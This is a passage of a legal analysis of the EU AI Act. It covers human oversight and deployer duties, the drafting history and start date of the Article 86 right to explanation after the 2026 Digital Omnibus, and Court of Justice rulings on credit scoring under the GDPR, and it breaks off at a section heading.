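Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

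Paragraph 4, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces;
- correctly interpret the output;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
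- intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

Understanding a system's capacities and limitations requires only system-level knowledge. Interpreting an output "correctly" is more demanding, and overseers must be able to do so "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This is the closest the text comes to mentioning explanation methods. "Available" could mean supplied with the system, in which case a provider's customers would have no tools or methods to take into account if it supplied none. If it means available on the market or in published research, a provider would at least have to consider whether an existing method suits its product. The words "for example" make it harder to read the clause as an obligation to supply any particular tool.

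The power to disregard an output offers a stronger argument for output-level explanations, because the overseer must be able to use that power "in any particular situation". A loan officer who knows only that the tool is right nine times out of ten cannot tell whether it is wrong about a particular applicant. If the officer can see that two payments recorded as missed lowered the applicant's score, and her bank statements show that she made them on time, the officer has a specific reason to override the score. But an officer can find grounds for doubt without an explanation from the tool. The instructions may warn that scores are less reliable for people with a short credit record, and the officer can see from the applicant's file whether she has one. Article 14 does not specify how good the overseer's reasons must be or where they must come from.

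The article requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. It singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, such as the scoring tool. A warning on the results screen might satisfy this requirement, even if officers went on approving and refusing loans exactly as the tool suggested.

Remote biometric identification is the only use for which Article 14 prescribes how people must check a result. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

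### What the deployer must do with all this

The provider can make oversight possible but cannot make the bank carry it out. Article 26(1), on the AI Act Service Desk's page, requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system in accordance with its instructions, which gives those instructions some legal force. If the provider instructs staff to read the list of inputs before refusing an application, the bank must take measures to ensure that they do. But Article 26(1) does not oblige the bank to ask for such a list if the instructions don't mention one.

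Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a bank officer can override the tool in theory but their manager treats every override as a mistake, the officer arguably lacks authority. An officer with two minutes per application may lack support. The bank remains free to organise its own staff and resources. Article 26(2) does not require the officer to record why the bank followed or rejected a score, but without such a record the bank will find it hard to explain an individual decision later.

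The duty to assign competent overseers matters more now that the amendment has softened the Act's general rule on AI literacy. Article 4 now requires providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee any individual's level. The amendment did not change Article 26(2), so the people who oversee a high-risk system must still be competent to do so.

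Article 26(9) requires deployers, where applicable, to use the information they receive under Article 13 for a data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires for some uses of personal data. The drafters did not add a similar link to Article 86. A bank can still use the instructions to answer an applicant, but the Act does not expressly require the software company to write them for that purpose.

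### Disclosure under Article 50

Article 50 also has "transparency" in its title, but it requires disclosure of AI use, not explanation. The European Commission's *Article 50* page sets out four duties:

- providers must ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system know this, unless it is obvious;
- providers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a way that machines can detect;
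- deployers must tell people when they expose them to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation;
- deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Each duty has further exceptions, mostly for law enforcement. The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, well before the rules for high-risk systems.

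The required information can be minimal. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* page, a notice about emotion recognition does not have to state the system's purpose. The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) call for the most disclosure from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as making bookings. Agents should disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for, but this does not include the reasons for their actions.

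Under the guidelines, the first duty does not cover back-office decision-support tools if users see only the output and cannot interact with the system, so it probably does not cover the scoring tool. If the bank took loan applications through a chatbot, applicants would have to be told that they were dealing with a machine, but that notice would include nothing about their scores.

Article 50 does not affect the duties for high-risk systems, so the bank must still give the applicant the notice that Article 26(11) requires. The guidelines allow deployers to combine this notice with the one under Article 50. Under Recital 137, compliance with the transparency duties does not show that the use of a system or its output is lawful.

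### The provisions compared

In the table, "disputed" marks duties that some lawyers read as extending to output-level explanations.

| Provision | Who owes the duty | Who receives the information | Level of explanation | Does "explain" appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(1), transparent operation | Provider | Deployer | System-level; output-level disputed | No |
| Article 13(3)(b)(iv), capabilities relevant to explaining outputs | Provider | Deployer | System-level description of any output-level function | Yes, "where applicable" |
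| Article 13(3)(b)(vii), interpreting outputs | Provider | Deployer | System-level | No |
| Article 13(3)(d), oversight measures | Provider | Deployer | System-level | No |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | Provider | National authorities and notified bodies | System-level | Only in Annex IV ("explaining"), about how software components fit together |
| Article 12, logs | Provider | Whoever controls the logs | None, but logs may allow an output-level explanation later | No |
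| Article 14(4), abilities of overseers | Provider | The deployer's overseers | System-level; output-level disputed | No |
| Article 26(1)–(2), following instructions and assigning oversight | Deployer | No one outside the deployer | None | No |
| Article 26(11), notice of use | Deployer | Affected person | None | No |
| Article 50, disclosure of AI use | Provider or deployer, depending on the duty | People who interact with the system, or whom it or its content reaches | None | No |

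## What the legislative record shows, and when the duties apply

Earlier drafts of the Act addressed the explanation of individual outputs more openly than the final text does. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament voted on its amendments in June 2023. The three institutions then negotiated in closed meetings known as trilogues and reached a deal in December 2023. These versions show which ideas the legislature considered and dropped, but they rarely show why.

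### A proposal without individual rights

The Commission's proposal put duties on providers and on "users", its word for deployers, but gave affected people no rights of their own. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) traces the reasoning in the Commission's explanatory memorandum. The Commission expected advance testing, risk management and human oversight to reduce the number of wrong or biased decisions. If something still went wrong, it expected transparency and traceability to let people obtain redress, presumably under existing EU and national law.

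On this model, the woman whose car loan the bank refused would have had no right to an explanation under the Act. She would have had to go to court and ask for the system's logs or technical documentation. AlgoSoc thinks this route could sometimes be easier than arguing that Article 86 applies.

*Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's consumer ministry, says one of the most contested questions was whether the Act should remain pure product safety law or also give individuals strong rights. It traces Article 86, at least indirectly, to a 2021 report for the same ministry in which Wendehorst suggested wording for such rights, though here she is assessing her own influence. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position contained an equivalent of Article 86, so the right came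 from Parliament.

### What Parliament asked for and what it got

The European Parliament introduced the right as Article 68c in its amendments of 14 June 2023. It adopted the whole package by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament and Council's official record of the procedure, so the vote is weak evidence of support for this one article. Negotiators kept the right in the trilogues but rewrote much of it.

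| | Parliament's Article 68c | Article 86 as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any high-risk system | Annex III systems, except critical infrastructure |
| Adverse impact, in the person's own view | On health, safety, fundamental rights, "socio-economic well-being" or rights deriving from the Act | On health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Entitlement | "to request" an explanation | "to obtain" explanations |
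| Content | The system's role, the "main parameters" of the decision and the related input data | The system's role and the "main elements" of the decision |
| Link to the provider's duties | Explanation "pursuant to Article 13(1)" | None |
| Exceptions in other laws | Must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate | Must comply with EU law |
| Overlap with the GDPR | Leaves the GDPR's rights unaffected | Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the right |

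For the loan applicant, the most concrete loss is the right to see the input data. Under Parliament's text, the bank would have had to show her the data it had fed into the scoring tool, including the two missed payments, and she could have spotted a mistake without an explanation of how the model works. But the negotiators may have cut the phrase because the GDPR already lets people obtain a copy of their personal data.

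The change from "parameters" to "elements" is harder to assess. EU law also uses "main parameters" in the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A bank could argue that the legislature knew this term and avoided it. But "elements" is a broad word, and a factor that largely determined a decision can naturally be called one of its main elements.

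One change, from a right to "request" an explanation to a right to "obtain" one, favours the affected person, because a deployer could in theory satisfy a right to request just by receiving the request. In April 2024, AlgoSoc still quoted "request" from the text agreed in the trilogues, which suggests that "obtain" was added late, perhaps when lawyers tidied up the drafting.

### How Article 13 came back to where it started

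The Commission's 2021 version of Article 13(1) already required systems to be transparent enough for users "to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". The final Act keeps almost the same wording but refers to deployers instead of users. Before it was adopted, the Parliament and the Council had both tried to replace the Commission's wording. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), a table that policy watchers compiled during the trilogues, compares the three institutions' versions.

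The Council wanted transparency that would enable users to understand the system and use it appropriately. Its sentence did not mention interpreting an output, and on its own it would have suggested that users needed to understand the system as a whole.

Parliament went much further in the other direction. Its Article 13(1) required that providers and users be able to reasonably understand how the system functions. It defined transparency as the use of all available technical means, in line with the generally acknowledged state of the art, to make the output interpretable. It also linked the provider's duty to the affected person by requiring that the user know enough about the system to explain its decisions to that person under Article 68c. A company that sold a scoring tool without an explanation function would have had to show that no suitable method existed. Parliament also wanted the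 instructions for use to cover how far a system can explain its decisions.

Most of this disappeared, but the qualified entry on explanation capabilities in Article 13(3)(b)(iv) survives. The 2021 proposal contained nothing like it. Parliament had also included "explainability" in the meaning of transparency in an article of general principles. In the final Act, that passage is in Recital 27, which refers to an expert group's non-binding ethics guidelines.

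### How much the drafting history can prove

These changes give providers a good argument that they need not equip deployers to explain individual outputs. Parliament proposed an express duty to make outputs interpretable by every available technical means, but the final text does not contain it. The legislature went back to a sentence that the Commission had written when the Act included no right to an explanation, so the Commission can hardly have written it to support that right. The negotiators also cut both cross-references between the two articles. A court that now imposed this duty on providers would restore much of what the negotiators had removed.

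The affected person can reply that the law around that sentence has changed. The final Act contains a right to an explanation, and under Recital 72 the provider's transparency should help deployers fulfil their obligations. Negotiators can also delete words from a draft because they find them superfluous or badly placed. On this view, Parliament won acceptance of the principle that oversight and testing are no substitute for telling people why they were refused, and the trilogues settled only the details.

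The rejection of a duty to use all available technical means is the best evidence in this record, because the wording was specific and nothing in the final Article 13 replaces it. It is evidence against a duty to supply the most advanced explanation method on the market. It is much weaker evidence against a duty to supply any explanation, since the legislature kept the requirement that deployers can interpret the output. The evidence on Article 86 is weaker still. Anyone who relies on the removal of "parameters" has to assume that the negotiators meant "elements" to require less, and Recital 171, the only official explanation of the article, contains nothing on this point.

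The 2023 amendments no longer have any formal standing. Parliament's position of 13 March 2024 replaced them, as a footnote in that position states (European Parliament, 2024). They also record only what Parliament wanted, since the Council, the other legislator, never adopted them. The Court of Justice makes limited use of drafting history, so the amendments are unlikely to decide a case alone.

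Wendehorst and Dorffner use the history more modestly. They note that the drafters deliberately made Article 86 wider than the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice then read the GDPR rule broadly, which removed much of the need for a separate right. The ruling came a day before the negotiators closed their deal, so they had little chance to adapt the text. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that the legislature cannot have intended a provision that adds nothing, so Article 86 must cover every use of an output that could materially influence a decision. This supports a wide view of which decisions the right covers, but it does not settle how deep the explanation has to go.

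### The 2026 postponement

Under the original timetable, the duties for Annex III systems and the right in Article 86 were both to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI gave them different start dates.

The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 gave the high-risk rules a flexible start date. They would have begun to apply some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and by fixed end dates at the latest. The legislature dropped the flexible start date and kept the end dates. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

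The amended Article 113, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. These sections contain the classification rules in Articles 6 and 7, the requirements for systems in Articles 8 to 15, and the duties of providers and deployers in Articles 16 to 27. They apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. According to Recital 40 of the Omnibus, the sections were postponed because standards, guidance and national authorities were late, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

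EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, disputes that reasoning. It argues that the response to late standards should have been timely guidance and better-funded authorities, and that the delay postpones accountability. The Commission itself had reminded governments during the negotiations that the standards are voluntary, so providers can comply without them.

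Because of the postponement, the Act does not yet require the bank or its supplier to provide instructions for use, keep logs, assign competent overseers or tell applicants that AI is involved. The route to redress that the Commission had in mind in 2021 is therefore also unavailable for now, since a court can order a company to hand over only the documents it has.

### Does Article 86 already apply?

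Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, has passed. Anyone refused a loan, a job or a benefit since then might therefore ask whether they already have a right to an explanation.

The case for an existing right starts from Article 113. Its list of exceptions is specific enough to treat one paragraph of Article 6 separately, but it does not include Article 86. The reasons in Recital 40 fit this omission fairly well, because a bank can tell a customer why it refused her without a harmonised standard. Article 86 also refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list is already available. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 86.

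The opposing view is that the right covers no systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the Act's definitions do not include that term. Systems in Annex III are high-risk only because Article 6(2) makes them so, and Article 6(2) does not apply until then. The annex does not itself make them high-risk, since its opening words describe the listed systems as high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(2)".

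The European Commission took this position before the Omnibus became law. Its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to a Council working group on 15 December, addressed Article 86 by name. The Commission explained that no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. Rules outside the postponed sections "may already apply" but have no practical effect, because nobody is yet subject to them. The presentation does not bind a court, and it concerned the proposal, which differed from the final text. But the proposal postponed the same three sections, so the same reasoning applies to the final text. The governments heard this explanation months before the deal and did not change Article 86, which suggests that they accepted the consequence.

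Legal commentary offers some indirect support. Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing before the Omnibus, discuss whether a system that Article 6(3) exempts from high-risk status also falls outside Article 86. Most commentators think it does, because the right depends on the system being high-risk. If the exemptions in Article 6 determine who has the right, it is hard to see how the right could operate before those exemptions apply. On the minority view, that Article 86 covers everything in Annex III regardless of the exemptions, there would already be systems to which the right could apply.

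Other publications are less helpful on when Article 86 applies. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, dates it to 2 August 2026, but at the time that was also the date for Annex III systems. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, lists the disclosure rules of Article 50 and the start of enforcement among the changes on that date and leaves out Article 86, but its overview is short, so the omission is weak evidence.

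Article 111(2) is a further obstacle for anyone who wants an explanation now. It covers high-risk systems that reached the market before "the date of application of Chapter III", which is 2 December 2027. "This Regulation" applies to the operators of those systems, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. Every scoring tool in use today reached the market before then. If the tool already counts as high-risk, Article 111(2) exempts the bank from the whole Act except its prohibitions, and so from Article 86. If it does not yet count as high-risk, Article 86 does not cover it.

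There are two arguments against this conclusion. The first is that Article 111(2) has no effect until December 2027, so Article 113 alone governs the time before. But then people would have a right to an explanation for sixteen months and lose it on the day the Act's main protections begin. The second is that Chapter III, through a flaw in the drafting, has no single date of application. Section 4, on notified bodies, has applied since August 2025, while Section 5, on standards and certificates, falls under the general date of August 2026. A court that chose the general date would exempt only systems on the market by then. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, and EDRi both assume the postponed dates, which fit the purpose of the amendment better.

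The Commission's view is therefore stronger. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but a deployer can probably decline a request until December 2027 without breaching it. The contrary view is also hard to reconcile with a broad reading of the right. If a bank has to explain why its tool returned 41, it needs help from the software company, and the legislature is unlikely to have started the bank's duty sixteen months before the company's. An early start is less of a problem if Article 86 requires the bank to explain only its decision.

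Anyone who wanted to test the point would also struggle to find an authority to complain to. The Future of Privacy Forum found in summer 2026 that only a limited number of Member States had notified the contact points for their supervisors, and that several had not yet appointed all of their authorities.

### Systems already in use

The exemption for existing systems has no general end date, so it will matter long after 2027. Recital 39 of the Omnibus attaches it to a system's type and model rather than to each copy. If the software company sold its scoring tool to one bank in 2026, it may keep selling the same version to other banks in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. On the wording of Article 111(2), those banks would not owe their applicants an explanation under Article 86 either.

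The recital can also be read less favourably to deployers, but it cannot override the article, which refers to operators and to the Regulation as a whole. The recital discusses placing systems on the market, additional certification and the provider's duty to comply after a change, all of which concern the product. One could argue from this that the exemption should spare companies from redesigning old software, and that telling a customer why she was refused requires no redesign.

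EDRi warns that the exemption rewards providers for getting systems onto the market before the deadline. The size of the reward depends on what ends the exemption. Recital 177 of the Act equates a significant change in design with a "substantial modification", which the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describe as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This test is hard to apply to older systems because most of them never went through such an assessment. Credit models need regular retraining on newer repayment records. If retraining counts as a significant change in design, the exemption will be short-lived for many banks; otherwise, a tool from 2026 could stay outside the Act for as long as customers buy it.

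Providers and deployers of high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The Omnibus kept this date from the original Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives a deadline of 31 December 2030 for some components of the EU's large border and police databases, such as the Schengen Information System.

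| System | Provider and deployer duties in Chapter III | Right to an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, first marketed from 2 December 2027 | From the start | From the start |
| Annex III, marketed earlier, private use, design unchanged | No date | No date, on the wording of Article 111(2) |
| The same system after a significant design change from 2 December 2027 | From the change | From the change |
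| Annex III, marketed earlier, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 | By 2 August 2030 |
| Annex I product, first marketed from 2 August 2028 | From the start | None, unless Annex III also covers the system |

A person whom a benefits office turned down with the help of an old system will thus gain the right by August 2030, while a customer of a private bank with an equally old system may never gain it. Whether the deadline applies depends on whom the provider intended the system for, and a ministry may well screen job applicants with a standard tool intended for private employers. The ministry could then argue that the 2030 date does not cover its tool, although such a narrow reading would defeat much of the purpose of giving the public sector a deadline.

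## What the Court of Justice has decided and been asked

The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted Article 86. Its two most relevant judgments concern the GDPR, and in both cases a company had refused someone a contract because of a credit score. The judgments settled much of a long argument about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. A district court in Sofia has since sent the Court questions about Article 86, which the Court has apparently not yet answered.

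### The argument over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It permits them only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In contract and consent cases, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also require the controller to disclose that it takes such decisions and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". It must do so without a request under Articles 13 and 14, and on request under Article 15.

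Recital 71 repeats the three safeguards of Article 22 and adds a fourth that appears in none of these articles, the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the argument in 2016. According to Gyevnar and colleagues, they derived a right to explanation from the right to contest a decision, read together with Articles 13 to 15. The idea is natural because a refusal is hard to contest without knowing the reasons for it.

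Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that the GDPR contained no such right. They argued that a recital cannot create one, and that the legislature had left the explanation out of Article 22 although Parliament wanted it there. They added that a controller must provide the Article 13 information when it collects the data, before there is any decision to explain, so the information can only describe the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so they thought it should mean the same thing. They concluded that people had only a limited right to be informed, which comes close to a system-level explanation.

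Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people exercise their rights, which a general description often will not do. They also doubted that one can explain a system without explaining its decisions. They reasoned that a fixed model always returns the same output for the same data, so anyone who fully understood the model and knew their own data could work out their own result. Few loan applicants could do that calculation, so this argument is weaker in practice than the first.

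Gyevnar and colleagues also cite Bayamlıoğlu, who would start from the right to contest a decision and ask what transparency a person needs to use it. They add an argument that doesn't depend on the GDPR. If the law requires reasons for a certain kind of decision regardless of who makes it, an organisation that replaces its caseworker with software should still have to give them.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

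The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) in Case C-634/21 concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA sells scores that estimate, for example, how likely someone is to repay a loan. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that person will behave as the others did.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some she believed was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

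If that was right, SCHUFA had taken no automated decision and did not have to give her information about the logic involved. The data protection authority of Hesse rejected her complaint. She took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Article 22 sets three conditions. First, there has to be a decision. The Court read that word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation, partly because Recital 71 mentions that a decision "may include a measure". Second, the decision has to rest solely on automated processing, which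 nobody disputed for the score itself. Third, it has to affect the person significantly, and the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is low.

The purpose of Article 22 supported the same reading. On a narrower reading, the agency would not have to explain the score because it took no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacks the information. The Court would not accept that gap in protection. It also held that such scoring is prohibited unless an exception in Article 22 applies. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German provision that might have supplied one, and the Court of Justice left that court to check whether the provision qualified.

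The judgment sets no threshold for drawing strongly on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, noted that in deciding whether a score was a decision, the Court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. The result could be different for a lender that regularly approves people with low scores, and the applicant will rarely know whether the lender does this. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), in a later revision, points out that Article 22 and Article 86 both make access to an explanation depend on knowing that the system had an effect, which is usually what the person hopes to learn from the explanation.

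The Court's case also involved two separate companies, whereas in the car loan example the bank runs the licensed tool itself and its own loan officer refused the applicant. Arguably the same reasoning applies, because the bank rejects scores below 50 unless the applicant offers security, and the officer's signature may change little. But the holding refers to a score that one company passes to another. If the officer actually weighed the applicant's expiring job contract, the bank also has a good argument that the decision was not solely automated. The Court has not yet ruled on a case like this.

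### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

*SCHUFA* established that a credit agency can owe this information, but not what the information has to include. That was the main issue in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract worth €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and the agency challenged the order in court, invoking trade secrecy. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency in October 2019, finding that CK could not understand how it had arrived at her score. The agency had told her the score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic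 data "equal weighting".

The agency provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna still refused to enforce the ruling. CK then sued the city. The Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the agency's information did not seem to match the facts. According to that information, CK had very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine exactly what it should enforce, and the expert listed the minimum information CK would need. The Court of Justice accepted only part of that list.

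| What the expert thought CK needed | The position after the judgment |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex | She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and she has a separate right of access to the data themselves. |
| The mathematical formula | A complex formula does not suffice, and the agency does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. |
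| The value the agency gave her for each factor | The Court did not rule on this item separately. |
| The ranges within which different data receive the same value | The Court did not rule on this item separately. |
| A list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the information | If the agency believes that the list contains protected data about other people, it must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much CK may see. |

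The Court first compared the language versions of the GDPR. Where the English text has *meaningful*, the Dutch word is closer to *useful* and the Romanian one to *relevant*. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It also read *logic* broadly, drawing on the Czech and Polish versions, which refer to procedure and principles. CK was therefore entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce her credit profile.

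The Court then reasoned that the information is meant to let people express a view on an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. This is close to the position of Selbst and Powles, and to Bayamlıoğlu's emphasis on contesting decisions. Citing Recital 71, the Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Wachter and her co-authors were right that the recital could not create such a right by itself, but the Court used it to find one in the words in Article 15 that they had read as a duty to describe the system.

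A controller cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also cannot refuse to explain the system because it is too complicated. This is demanding for a company whose model nobody can interpret. The judgment does not address what happens if the available methods yield only approximate reasons for a score, but the words "actually applied" suggest that a merely plausible explanation would not be enough.

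The Court gave the example that, for profiling like the agency's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the bank's statement in the car loan example that the applicant would have scored 58 without her two missed payments. The Court said only that the national court *could* find this sufficient, so controllers cannot assume that one such sentence will always be enough. If the agency's actual assessment of CK differed from what it told her, it would also have to explain the difference.

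The GDPR right is therefore at least partly a right to an output-level explanation. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the person concerned is entitled to learn how the decision was taken "in respect of" them. Some national courts have required less. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered disclosure only of aggregate weights, which apply across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Such weights give only a system-level explanation, which is hard to reconcile with a right to an explanation of the result.

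The same paper describes scholars as still divided between a very limited right to be informed and a full right to explanation. The limited version is now hard to defend for solely automated decisions, though there is more room to disagree about how detailed the explanation must be. The Court's answer covers only decisions within Article 22. Because Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least in those cases", it can still be argued that the right extends to some decisions in which a human took part.

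### How the Court weighs trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. In Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR precludes such a rule. Authorities and courts have to balance the interests in each case, and a Member State cannot decide the result in advance.

The right to see how an agency calculates scores is limited. The Court accepted that data protection has to be balanced against other rights, including those in trade secrets and software copyright, but the person must still get some information. A controller that wants to withhold something on these grounds must disclose it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

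This procedure also helps with the Vienna court's fear that controllers could give false information. CK could not check what the agency told her, but a court that has the formula and comparable scores can. The drawback is that she must first file a complaint or a lawsuit. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian judgment in her favour, in a dispute that had begun with a contract worth €10 a month.

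Trade secrets should be less of an obstacle where a short explanation is enough. The bank reveals very little about its supplier's model by telling one applicant how two missed payments affected her score. An expert who wants to test whether that statement is true needs much more information about the model.

### The proposal to reword Article 22

Both judgments interpret GDPR rules that the Commission wants to change. In November 2025, it published a Digital Omnibus proposal to amend the GDPR and other digital laws, alongside a separate proposal to amend the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the Court in SCHUFA treated that right as a prohibition with exceptions. The Commission's version would instead list the cases in which organisations may take such decisions.

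The three cases would remain, but the one for contracts would become wider. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could then find it easier to justify refusing loans automatically without the applicant's consent.

This rewording would not by itself remove the right to information about the logic involved, so the Dun & Bradstreet judgment would remain largely relevant. If companies automated more decisions as a result, more people could rely on it. *Decoding Europe's Digital Regulatory Framework*, a legal guide to developments up to December 2025, lists the Digital Omnibus as a proposal, and the change to Article 22 does not appear to have become law since. The Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted in 2026, is a different law and did not make that change.

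### Yettel Bulgaria: seventeen questions about a phone bill

The Sofia District Court lodged the first reference on the AI Act on 25 November 2024, as Case C-806/24. The mobile operator Yettel Bulgaria had sued a customer over unpaid phone bills, and the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86, according to a post on Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. Two of the post's authors had represented Dun & Bradstreet in the Austrian case.

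The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), contains seventeen questions, of which five cite Article 86. Among other things, the Sofia court wanted to know:

- whether Article 86 applies to consumer contracts, and entitles customers to know which algorithm calculated their invoices and what elements and parameters went into it;
- whether a court may demand the "black box data", the source code and the algorithm from the operator;
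- whether a judge can review the automated decision in court proceedings;
- whether automatically generated invoices must be in plain, intelligible language;
- whether lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" must be involved when a company uses such a system;
- whether a customer may have to pay part of the legal costs if the operator explained its algorithm only after suing.

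Most of the other questions concern the fee for ending the contract early. For example, the court asked whether Yettel could base this fee on the standard monthly price when the customer had agreed to a lower promotional one.

Article 86 was an unpromising basis for this case because it did not apply in 2024 and phone billing is not one of the uses in Annex III. Software that only multiplies minutes by a tariff is probably not an AI system either. The article also gives courts no power to obtain evidence, so a judge who wants to see source code would have to find that power elsewhere. The question about costs is more interesting, because it would matter for any right to an explanation that sets no deadline. A company that explains itself only in court may have caused a lawsuit that an earlier explanation would have prevented.

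Parsa, an academic and lawyer in Brussels, sees the case as a sign that the rules on algorithms, data protection and contracts increasingly overlap. She argues that companies must not use automation to weaken fundamental rights. Her note cites an "order" of 25 November 2024, but that is when the Sofia court lodged its questions, and the Court of Justice did not rule that day.

No judgment answering the seventeen questions in C-806/24 appears to exist, and it is unclear how the case ended. Covington had expected a judgment by mid-2026, and *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) still treated the case as undecided in late May 2026. However, the Sofia court made a second request in the same dispute in July 2025. It would have had little reason to do so if it still expected an answer to the first, so the first may have failed or lapsed by then.

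On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice held the second request, Case C-502/25, manifestly inadmissible because the Sofia court had not provided sufficient information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). The Official Journal notice does not reproduce the questions or mention Article 86.

### What an inadmissibility order settles

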